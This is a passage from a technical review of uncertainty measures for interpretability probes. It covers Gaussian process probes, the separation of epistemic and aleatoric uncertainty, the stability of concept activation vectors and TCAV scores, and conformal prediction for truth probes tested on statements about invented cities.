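An example with photographs shows how the measures change as labelled examples are added. With one rabbit as a positive example, GPP used CoCa's representations to give a new rabbit picture a judged probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to the 0.6 mentioned earlier. Adding a second rabbit raised it again if the rabbit was labelled positive, but lowered it to 0.37 if it was labelled negative. Episteme rose with each added example. This behaviour is sensible, although a handful of pictures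 can't show how reliable it is.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A probe with a good measure of its own uncertainty should be able to flag inputs unlike its training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images from 3D Shapes and 1,024 images of random noise, using the variance of f as the warning signal. In a similar test on photographs with CoCa and ResNet-50, they trained probes on ten pairs of animal groups, such as dogs and snakes, and mixed 128 new pictures of the same animals with 128 noise images.

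The alternatives included the bootstrapped ensemble, the distance to the nearest training examples, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of a class relative to the spread of that class. GPP was consistently close to the best, though it wasn't the best on every task. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because it requires an estimate of the spread in every direction, and a small training set covers only a few directions.

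Random noise is an easy case because it doesn't resemble any photograph. In practice, a probe trained on cats and dogs is more likely to be given a fox, and a fruit probe trained on supermarket produce is more likely to be given an acorn. These tests don't show that GPP would detect that either is unfamiliar. Its variance depends only on angles, so it may well fail to detect an input that is unusual in another way, such as having an activation vector ten times the normal length.

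### Can anyone separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice?

GPP belongs to a large family of methods that report epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, but several studies have found that such methods don't really separate them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) concludes that no existing approach does so in practice. It split a model's total uncertainty into two parts in the usual way and found that the parts were strongly correlated, at 0.78 or more. For an ensemble of deep networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the two parts captured the same thing.

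Two measures that similar should also be interchangeable, and they seem to be. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes results in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human annotators as well as aleatoric ones did.

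Part of the correlation is built into the arithmetic. Alea and the mutual information add up to the entropy of the judged probability:

H(E[g]) = alea + I(y; g)

Neither part can be negative, so both must be small when the judged probability is close to 0 or 1. In a test set with many easy inputs, this alone makes the two parts rise and fall together. Among inputs with the same judged probability, one part rises as the other falls, and any error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A probe that underestimates its lack of evidence will therefore overestimate fuzziness.

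Such errors are common. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two popular ways of separating the uncertainties and found that neither worked. It warns that strict regularisation, which restricts how far a model can adapt to its data, can make epistemic uncertainty show up as aleatoric. For example, a GPP with a Beta(10, 10) prior would report 0.67 nats of fuzziness before seeing any labels.

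Another position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), argues that current methods miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. For a linear probe such as GPP, that part includes the possibility that no linear classifier is right, as in the earlier subject-verb agreement example. The paper also cites evidence that a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty can collapse as the network grows, when it should increase.

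One of the three main replies is to look for better tests. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that no definition of the two kinds of uncertainty is universally accepted, so a method can fail by one definition and pass by another. They released 13 partly synthetic datasets for which the correct posterior is known, so researchers can compare each estimate with the true value. GPP's test with changed labels had a known answer for fuzziness, but not for how uncertain the probe should have been after 8 or 32 examples.

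*JUCAL* (2026) tries to correct the estimates by calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty jointly. A researcher could improve GPP in a similar way by choosing its prior and strength by log-loss on held-out labels rather than by eye. Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the features in use, so a researcher could add a second layer's activations to the probe's input. If the aleatoric uncertainty then drops, some of it came from the choice of layer.

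Collecting more data is a more direct way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and it makes fewer assumptions than reading both values from a single fit. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) gathers more examples where a model is uncertain, retrains the model and repeats the process. Uncertainty that shrinks was epistemic, and the rest counts as aleatoric. This suits probes well because retraining one takes seconds, although somebody still has to label the new examples.

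The position paper on language model agents instead advises researchers to start from the task and pick whichever estimate works, whatever it is called. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* similarly suggests combining specialised estimates, each tracking one kind of uncertainty and largely unaffected by the other. GPP can partly follow this advice, because the variance of f is a fair guide to where more labels would help and, where that variance is low, the judged probability is a fair guide to how mixed the labels are.

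Most of the negative results come from deep networks, whose posteriors researchers can only approximate roughly. GPP is much simpler, and its Gaussian model has an exact formula for the posterior, so its two measures may separate better. Its tests on 3D Shapes suggest that they do, but none of the benchmarks above appears to include GPP.

### Later uses

Since 2023, the methods most similar to GPP have still mostly been used on images and other sensor data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fits a Gaussian process classifier with a linear kernel to the frozen representations of 16 models for satellite and other geographic data. The paper presents this as an exploratory alternative to a linear probe and compares it with an ensemble of five linear probes and with *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a probe's scores by one fitted number. The classes come from four standard datasets, so the aim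 is more to classify reliably than to find out what the models represent.

*Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (Gaus, Schneider et al., 2025) uses a Gaussian process to explain why a robot has failed to align two 3D scans of an object. The Gaussian process gives a probability and a variance to each of three concepts, which are possible causes of the failure: sensor noise, a bad starting position and too little overlap between the scans. The robot can then respond to the likely cause, for example by moving its camera when something blocks the view.

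When the classifier is uncertain, a person labels the examples with the highest mutual information between label and classifier, after similar ones are grouped to avoid near-duplicates. This consistently worked better than labelling random examples. Wang and colleagues had suggested this kind of active learning as a next step for GPP. But Gaus and colleagues first trained their network to predict the same three concepts, so the classifier's success is little evidence of what a network represents without such training.

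Both studies summarise the training data with a small set of representative points, called inducing points. GPP's exact update requires inverting a matrix with one row per example, so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) also uses Gaussian processes on a frozen network's activations, but to measure how far to trust the network's own output. A copy of the *GPax* library, modified for another project on uncertainty, is one of the few signs of direct reuse.

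Researchers have used related tools for different questions about language models. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, and uses them to judge whether the language model's answer is correct. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trains probes to find the tokens where a small model is uncertain mainly because it lacks knowledge. A larger model provides the labels that separate this kind of uncertainty from the other kind, and the probes only learn to predict those labels.

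*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) is the closest work in purpose to GPP. In it, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues study how three language models represent numbers and digits during arithmetic. They use Bayesian model comparison to decide which shape, such as a helix or a torus, best describes the activations for a concept. They accept a shape only if the data are about 150 times as probable under it as under a smooth curve with no repeating pattern. This measures confidence in a geometric description, whereas GPP measures confidence in the label of a particular input.

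GPP needs only vectors and labels, so it isn't restricted to images, but it can't be used on commercial models that don't expose their activations. A language model's vectors might need some preparation before the kernel is applied. If they all share a large common component, the cosine between any two could be 0.9 or higher, and a single positive example would then give every input a judged probability of about 0.97. Subtracting the average vector first would reduce this effect.

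Vector length may also cause problems. Kumar and colleagues found that the length of activation vectors varies widely, and they repeated their analysis with all vectors rescaled to the same length. GPP's kernel does nearly the same automatically. This helps if length is irrelevant to the concept, but it discards information if the model uses length to encode the concept. For long vectors, the appended 1 also becomes negligible, which forces every classifier's boundary to pass close to the origin. A concept whose boundary lies elsewhere would then look poorly represented, and GPP's reported confidence in that result would be high.

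## How much does a probe change when its training examples change?

Retraining a probe on different examples of the same concept can change its direction by 30 degrees or more. This variation shrinks as the training set grows, but some scores that researchers compute from the direction stabilize much more slowly, and in one special case they never stabilize.

### One concept, a thousand probes

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much a probe changes with its training examples, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "island", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that didn't. They trained a logistic regression probe on 1,000 randomly drawn descriptions of each kind, and repeated the draw and the training 1,000 times.

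For "bird", the cosine similarity between two of these probes was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, which is an angle of 26 to 37 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the probes' directions were clearly related. Any two training sets shared nearly a fifth of their descriptions, so probes trained on sets with no overlap would probably differ slightly more.

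Zhao and colleagues replace the single vector with a normal distribution, which they call the Gaussian Concept Subspace. Its centre is the average of the 1,000 trained vectors. They give each coordinate its own variance and ignore correlations between coordinates. They represent the concept with new vectors drawn from within one standard deviation of the centre.

The drawn vectors had similarities above 0.93 with one another and about 0.88 to 0.93 with the trained ones. The rule for drawing them is enough to produce these figures, although Zhao and colleagues take them as evidence that the method gives more consistent vectors. If pairs of trained vectors have an average similarity of 0.85, and every coordinate of a drawn vector must lie within one standard deviation of its mean, the drawn vectors will have a similarity of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the trained ones, whatever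 the concept.

The drawn vectors also classified descriptions at least as well as the trained ones. But the comparison was unequal, because each trained vector was tested on about 8,000 descriptions that weren't in its training set, while the drawn vectors were tested on all 10,000, including those used to determine the centre. An average of many noisy directions may well be better than a single one, but this test can't show by how much.

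Another test used the vectors to steer Llama-2-7B towards joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones, and GPT-4o graded the results. The best average joyfulness was 2.98 for the new method, 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data, and 1.80 for the difference between the average joyful and average angry representations. At its best setting, the new method produced more coherent text than the single probe. But these grades are very noisy. Zhao and colleagues steered with the average of the drawn vectors, which should be close to the centre whether the draws come from within one standard deviation or within five. At the same steering strength, these two nearly identical averages scored 2.98 and 1.68.

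Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 probes vary because a concept has many facets and fills a region of the representation space. The spread may instead be estimation error, in which case it should shrink when each probe gets more training examples.

### Why more examples steady the direction

A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the direction that a linear classifier finds for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the name in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they trained a classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. They needed few concept images, only 30 in some experiments. Random images are easy to collect, but the CAV changes with the batch used.

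Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how large this effect is. They keep the n concept examples fixed and let the number N of random examples grow. If β_N is the CAV from N random examples and β_∞ is the vector it approaches, then for logistic regression

√N(β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

The errors in the CAV follow a normal distribution when N is large, and their variance falls as 1/N. The proof assumes that the CAV converges as N grows, that random examples lie on every side of the average concept example, and that extreme activations are rare.

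The result is easiest to see for a *difference-of-means* CAV, which is the average concept representation minus the average random one. The concept average is fixed, so all the variance comes from the random average. That average is taken over N independent draws, so its variance is the variance of a single draw divided by N, and ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth.

This variance leaves out the choice of concept examples. If these are also a random sample, the total variance is

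V_concept/n + V_random/N

where the two V's are the variances of single examples. Suppose V is the same for both and there are 50 concept images, about the average in Broden, a widely used collection. Raising N from 50 to 5,000 only halves the total variance, because the 50 concept images contribute as much as before. A CAV can thus be very stable across random batches and still change a lot with another 50 pictures of stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed in an additional experiment that CAVs also become steadier with more concept examples.

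If the same rule holds for the language model probes, training each probe on ten times as many descriptions would raise a typical similarity from 0.85 to about 0.98. The width of the Gaussian Concept Subspace would then depend mainly on the decision to train each probe on 2,000 descriptions, and would be a poor measure of how many facets a concept has.

### The TCAV score and its test

Accuracy shows whether a network's activations contain information about stripes, but not whether the network uses it to recognise zebras. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) for this second question. Let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra" given the activations a at some layer, and let v be the CAV for stripes. The *sensitivity* of an input x is the rate at which h changes as the activations move along v:

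S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

The *TCAV score* is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If moving along the stripes direction raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S(x) matters, so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a CAV. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random images. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a correction for testing two hypotheses.

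This test accounts for chance differences between random batches, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs gives a t-value of 4.5 when compared with 0.5, which is highly significant even though the concept makes almost no difference.

The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so it doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of those images. As a result, it can find a meaningless concept significant. Suppose the "concept" is 30 photographs picked at random, and each run compares them with 30 other random photographs. For simplicity, assume the CAV is a difference of means and all zebra pictures have the same gradient, so that each run scores either 0 or 1. By chance, the 30 fixed photographs lean slightly towards or away from "zebra", and this lean affects all 500 runs. The long-run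 average score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the test would find this concept significant about 90% of the time. A better check would be to score many random sets as if each were the concept, and see whether the score for stripes stands out from theirs.

The test also cannot show that the CAV represents the intended concept. If every striped image also shows an animal, the direction may partly represent animals in all 500 runs.

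### When the sign stays a coin flip

Sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's coordinates, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score is different because it depends only on signs. Suppose the estimated sensitivity of one input is normal around its true value μ with variance σ²/N. The chance that it is positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table takes σ as 1.

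| Random examples | Standard deviation of S | Chance of a positive sign if μ = 0 | Chance of a positive sign if μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 50% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 50% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 50% | 99.9% |

When the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate approaches zero as N grows but is always as likely to fall above zero as below it. So the variance of the vote is 0.25 at any N, the maximum for a value between 0 and 1.

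Averaging over a whole class may not reduce the variation between runs much, because all the inputs share one CAV. Suppose that out of 100 zebra pictures, 70 have clearly positive sensitivities, 10 have clearly negative ones, and 20 have the same gradient and a true sensitivity of zero. In each run, those 20 sensitivities come out either all positive or all negative, so the TCAV score is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.7 in the other half, however many random images each run uses.

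A true sensitivity of exactly zero is a special case, though. If the values for different pictures are spread smoothly around zero, a larger N leaves fewer of them so close to zero that their sign is uncertain, and the variance of the score eventually falls. Wenkmann and Garreau retrained CAVs with N between 10 and 300 for image, text and tabular models. They report that the variance of the score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings, but the curves they fitted to their results are more mixed. The table gives the values of these curves for texture concepts such as "striped" at one layer of ResNet-50. If the variance were proportional to 1/N, every variance would fall by a factor of 30.

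| Way of fitting the CAV | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | TCAV score variance, N = 10 | TCAV score variance, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |

The TCAV score's variance falls more slowly than the CAV's, but with difference of means it still falls by a factor of about 10. With the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, both variances barely fall. This is possibly because the software fits the support vector machine by small updates from randomly ordered examples, which may add noise.

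In a separate check on tabular data, changing the random seed for the starting weights had little effect on the variance, so error bars computed across seeds would leave out most of the variation described here.

For researchers who need a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend difference of means with as many random examples as possible. They cite an earlier estimate that this method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They suggest it for steering, among other uses, although it was the least effective method in Zhao and colleagues' steering test. A stable direction isn't necessarily useful, and Wenkmann and Garreau don't compare how well the methods work in applications.

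The recommended method for getting a stable TCAV score is to split the random examples into several batches, train a CAV on each, and average the scores. If the variance of a single score doesn't depend on the number of random examples, averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s.

### Averaging the votes or smoothing them

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with the advice to split the examples. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, and noisier signs pull the average score towards 0.5. They would train one CAV on all the examples and replace the yes-or-no vote of each input with a smooth one:

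vote = Φ(αS)

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity close to zero counts as about one half. The parameter α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero, and a very large α reproduces the ordinary vote.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α. One is √(N/(s−1))/σ, which gives the same average as splitting the examples into s batches, but with a lower variance. The other is √N/σ, which makes the vote equal to a posterior probability:

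P(μ > 0 | S) = Φ(√N S/σ)

For example, if the estimated sensitivity is one standard deviation above zero, the vote is 0.84.

This reading assumes that the estimate is normally distributed around the true sensitivity with a known standard deviation, and that every true sensitivity is equally likely before we see the data. This flat prior gives no weight to a sensitivity of exactly zero, so if many of the concepts on a researcher's list are irrelevant, the posterior will understate the uncertainty about them. The "true" sensitivity is only the value that unlimited examples from the same source would give, so a biased set of concept images biases the answer.

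The formula applies to one input at a time. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues estimate how the CAV's coordinates vary and use this to calculate a separate standard deviation for each input. They then average the probability of a positive sensitivity over the class.

The next table compares the methods for one input and a total of 400 examples, with σ again equal to 1. Without noise, the vote for a true sensitivity of 0.1 would be 1.

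| Method | Mean if μ = 0 | Standard deviation if μ = 0 | Mean if μ = 0.1 | Standard deviation if μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary vote | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Average of 16 votes, 25 examples each | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Smooth vote with the same mean as the 16 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Smooth vote as a posterior probability | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Splitting makes the score for a neutral concept much steadier, but it also makes a real but weak influence look close to neutral. The posterior setting keeps most of the signal but doesn't remove the instability. When the true sensitivity is zero, the posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as with a one-sided p-value. This holds at any N, because the vote gets sharper as the estimate improves. If someone tests 100 irrelevant concepts, they should expect about five to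 get a probability above 95%.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten classes and 40 to 400 examples per CAV. They redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. For the averaged score, they split the examples into five batches. The ordinary score varied most. The smooth score that was matched to the averaged score had the lowest variance and nearly the same error as the averaged score.

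The better smooth score depended on which of two reference CAVs counted as the right answer. The pooled reference compared all the birds with an attribute to all the birds without it, so its direction partly reflects which species have the attribute. To reduce that effect, the balanced reference made the comparison within each species and then averaged the results. The posterior setting did best against the pooled reference, while the more cautious setting generally did better against the balanced one. With some of the smooth methods, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because the CAV was converging to the pooled direction.

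Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so a researcher who only wants to know whether stripes matter more than dots can use either the smoothed or the unsmoothed score. The choice matters more for someone who reads a score of 0.7 as the strength or certainty of a concept's influence.

### A width without retraining

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, a method that calculates an interval for each concept score from two angles, without retraining. It doesn't need labelled concept images because it uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space.

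The angle θ compares a single image with the concept's name, so cos θ is high if CLIP scores the picture as a close match for the word "grass". The angle α (unrelated to the α in α-TCAV) describes the whole concept. U-ACE finds the direction in the probed network that best reproduces CLIP's "grass" scores over a set of images, and cos α is the cosine similarity between that direction's scores and CLIP's. It is close to 1 if the network's activations contain the information CLIP uses to recognise grass.

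The network's own direction for grass may therefore differ from CLIP's by an angle α. An image at an angle θ from CLIP's direction is then between θ−α and θ+α from the network's. Since

cos(θ ± α) = cos θ cos α ∓ sin θ sin α

the score has a centre of cos θ cos α and a width of sin θ sin α on either side. The table works this out for an image with cos θ = 0.8, for which sin θ is 0.6.

| Fit between the network and CLIP | Centre | Width | Interval |
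|---|---|---|---|
| Good, cos α = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Poor, cos α = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | −0.43 to 0.75 |

When the probe fits well, the network clearly represents the image as containing the concept, but when it fits poorly, even the sign of the score is unknown.

Piratla and colleagues intend the width to cover both a lack of information about the concept in the network and ambiguity in the images. Because the width is a single number, it can't show which of the two is responsible. A network that merges clear cases can produce the same α as a concept that is hard to see in the images.

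The width also doesn't measure how much data the method had. If the layer has 512 activations and the fit uses only 300 images, some direction nearly always reproduces CLIP's 300 scores exactly. α is then zero, and so is the width, even though the method had little data. Checking the fit on other images would reveal this problem.

The second step of U-ACE does respond to missing data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the network's class scores from the concept scores. Its prior pulls a concept's weight towards zero when the interval around that concept's score is wide. In a test with coloured images, leaving out red or green pictures made the importance of the missing colour much more uncertain, as it should.

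This step also made the results less dependent on the choice of images. Piratla and colleagues ranked concepts by their importance to a scene-recognition network, once with each of two image collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change in a concept's rank was 0.19 for U-ACE, 0.41 for TCAV, and 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods based on CLIP. In a separate test of quality on bird photographs, however, TCAV came closer than U-ACE to the rankings produced by a regression on human concept labels, although TCAV needs labelled concept images.

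Piratla and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, a relative of the bootstrapped ensembles that Wang and colleagues used. They re-estimated each concept's direction 100 times and measured how much the scores varied. As the correct answer for each of 215 concepts, they took the error rate of a linear classifier trained on human labels. The similarity to these error rates was 0.36 for U-ACE's widths but −0.13 for repeated sampling, and they conclude that repeated sampling is a poor measure of uncertainty. (The figures can't be plain cosine similarities, as the paper describes them, because variances and error rates are never negative. They may be correlations.)

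The comparison shows that repeated sampling is bad at finding concepts that a linear classifier can't read, because it measures only how much an estimate depends on the sample. A probe can make the same errors each time it is retrained. For example, retraining the earlier linear probe for subject-verb agreement on another large set of sentences would barely change it, and it would still be wrong 40% of the time.

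## Can a probe say that it does not know?

Researchers can make a probe withhold its answer, but the main method does this only for inputs near the probe's decision boundary, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs that fall far from it. They can also train a probe to answer "neither", though the evidence so far suggests that this only adds one more label. Most of this evidence comes from truth probes, which use a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

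Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a score of 0.5 from a truth probe is ambiguous. The language model may be uncertain about the statement, or the probe may lack "discriminative power" and be unable to tell true statements from false ones. Calibration alone wouldn't remove this ambiguity, though they blame it on a lack of calibration. If half of the test statements are true, a probe that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

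### Why a sigmoid is not enough

Many truth probes are support vector machines or mean-difference probes, which output a signed distance d from a boundary. Researchers often pass d through the sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−d)), to get a number between 0 and 1. The result is a calibrated probability only if d equals the logarithm of the odds that the statement is true.

Passing a support vector machine's distances through a sigmoid doesn't necessarily give calibrated probabilities. The fit sets the scale so that the edges of the gap between the classes are at distances of 1 and −1, and the sigmoid turns a distance of 1 into 0.73. But the share of statements at that distance that are true could be 60% or nearly 100%, because the fit doesn't tie distance to frequency.

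The mean-difference probe in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests comes closer, because it also adjusts for how widely the activations spread in each direction. Its sigmoid would give exactly the right probability if true and false statements were equally common and their activations followed normal distributions with the same known spread. Real activations may not meet these conditions, and a few thousand training statements are too few to estimate the spread well in several thousand directions. Platt scaling is safer because it fits the scale to labelled examples.

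### Conformal prediction with nine statements

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of labels instead of a probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, and the method uses labelled examples held out from training, called a *calibration set*, to meet that target.

Suppose the calibration set has nine statements. The first step is to find the *margin* of each one, which is its distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. For a new statement, the method tries each label in turn. It assumes that the label is correct, works out the margin the statement would then have, and calculates

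p = (1 + number of calibration margins no larger than this one) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. A small p means that few calibration statements fit their own labels this badly. The method keeps every label whose p is above a chosen level α. The table uses an α of 0.2, which gives sets that contain the correct label 80% of the time. Both probes are invented.

| | Accurate probe | Weaker probe |
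|---|---|---|
| Calibration margins | 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 | −1.5, −0.8, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7 |
| Score 2.0: p for "true" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score 2.0: p for "false" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score 2.0: set | true | true |
| Score 0.2: p for "true" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score 0.2: p for "false" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score 0.2: set | empty | true, false |

A set with one label is a definite answer. A set with both labels means the calibration data can't rule out either one, and an empty set means neither label fits as well as correct labels usually do.

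With margins, an empty set shows only that the input is near the boundary, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. The accurate probe rarely puts a statement as close to the boundary as 0.2, so a score of 0.2 gives an empty set. The weaker probe often puts statements on the wrong side, so the same score gives both labels. For a given α, a binary probe can produce empty sets or two-label sets, but not both. Either probe gives a p of 1.0 for "true" to a statement with a score of 9, which is far beyond anything in the calibration set. The method therefore misses strange inputs that land far from the boundary, which the variance of a Gaussian process probe is meant to flag.

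### What the guarantee covers

The 80% guarantee holds if the new statement and the nine calibration statements are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the ten is equally likely. The new statement's margin under its correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The method drops the correct label only if this margin is the lowest or second lowest, which happens two times in ten. This argument assumes nothing about the probe, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one.

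But the guarantee is an average over all inputs, and it may not hold for the sets with one label. If half of the sets contain both labels, and 90% of all sets contain the correct label, the single-label sets are right only 80% of the time. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration statements and an α of 0.2, the true coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 statements and an α of 0.1, it typically differs from 90% by about one point.

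The guarantee also fails if new inputs don't resemble the calibration data. A probe calibrated on statements about European capitals has no guarantee for statements about drugs, or even about small towns.

Conformal prediction can't distinguish a fuzzy concept from a missing one either, because it uses only scores and labels. With an α of 0.1 and plenty of calibration data, it returns both labels for every word in the merged and divided cases described earlier.

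### Cities that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth probes on 16 open language models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. They built three datasets, one about cities and their countries, one about drugs and the conditions they treat, and one about the meanings of words. Each dataset has 6,900 to 8,500 statements. About half of the statements contain "not".

Each dataset also includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up the names by recombining short runs of letters from real ones. They discarded names found in reference lists. For places, drugs and diseases, they also discarded names that resembled web search results. A language model is very unlikely to have learned anything about Staakess, so they count these statements as neither true nor false.

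They trained three types of binary probe on only true and false statements, and used the same two kinds of statement to calibrate conformal prediction with an α of 0.1. They counted the answer as "neither" when a statement's prediction set didn't contain exactly one label. A probe that tracked truth should have placed statements about the invented cities between the two classes, but many fell well inside one of them. The table shows how the mean-difference probe labelled these statements for four of the language models.

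| Language model | Labelled true | Labelled false | Counted as "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 34% | 23% | 42% |

The errors also differ between models. Probes classify most statements about invented cities as false for Gemma-7B and as true for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that the result depends on where the fitted direction happens to place them. These errors don't violate the conformal guarantee, because the calibration data contained no invented cities.

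The mean-difference probe also labelled text true or false where there was no claim to judge. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied it to every token of a sentence, it labelled words such as "the" and "of" before the sentence had stated anything. In one case it correctly labelled a statement false at the full stop, then switched to true at the question mark of a follow-up question.

### Training a third answer

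Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, *sAwMIL* (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), includes the invented statements in its training data. It also uses the vectors of all tokens in a statement, because the signal may not be at the last token.

The method trains three probes, for "true", "false" and "neither". To train the probe for "true", it first fits a support vector machine that treats each true statement as a bag of vectors, only a few of which need to carry the signal. Every token of the other statements has to fall on the negative side. The method then scores all tokens in the true statements and keeps the highest-scoring ones as positive examples, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." It relabels the remaining tokens as negative and trains an ordinary support vector machine on the new labels. Finally, the method converts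 the outputs of the three probes into three probabilities that add up to 1 and uses conformal prediction to turn these into a set of labels.

The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Counting every test statement, sAwMIL's average score over the 16 models was 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on drugs and 0.87 on words. The mean-difference probe with conformal prediction scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on cities and between 0.48 and 0.60 on drugs, depending on the model.

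Much of this gap probably comes from the training data. The binary probes were not trained on invented statements, so the comparison mostly shows that a probe handles a class better after training on it. A simpler support vector machine with the same three classes did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token. It did worse than sAwMIL when both used every token, and when both were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

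### Is "neither" a measure of uncertainty?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as "neither" if the language model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support the statement or its negation. This should include statements about facts the model never learned, such as their example of a false statement about Bissau, a city that a model may not have come across in training. But when they trained sAwMIL, they labelled every real statement true or false, whether or not the language model knew the answer.

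The trained probes apply "neither" almost only to statements about invented names. Across the 16 models and three datasets, sAwMIL labelled at most 4% of the true statements and at most 3% of the false ones "neither". The clearest case is the chat version of Gemma-7B on the drug dataset. The probe gave no single label for 35% of the statements about real drugs, yet it labelled no more than 1% of them "neither", compared with 94% of the statements about invented drugs.

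"Neither" therefore works as one more label. Probes trained on one dataset still scored an average of 0.63 to 0.81 on the other two, so the signal is not specific to one kind of name. It may mean that the language model doesn't recognise a name, which would be useful to detect. But both place names in an invented city statement are made up, so these statements don't test whether a probe can detect if the model knows a particular fact. A harder test would put an invented city in a real country, or use real events from after the model's training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest something like the second option as future work.

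They also steered the language models along the "true" direction and found that this usually affected correct answers more than random ones. They didn't report the same test for the "neither" direction, so it is unclear whether the models use that signal.

### When the probe withholds an answer

sAwMIL can also abstain, which it does when the conformal set is empty or contains several labels. Abstention looks like a better candidate for "I don't know", but it doesn't follow the probe's error rate. The table gives Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results for Llama-3-8B.

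| Real statements | Wrong label | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, true | 1% | 12% |
| Cities, false | 1% | 14% |
| Words, true | 12% | 0% |
| Words, false | 14% | 0% |

The probe abstained on about one in eight city statements, although the answers it did give were almost all correct. It never abstained on the word statements, even though it got about one in eight of them wrong.

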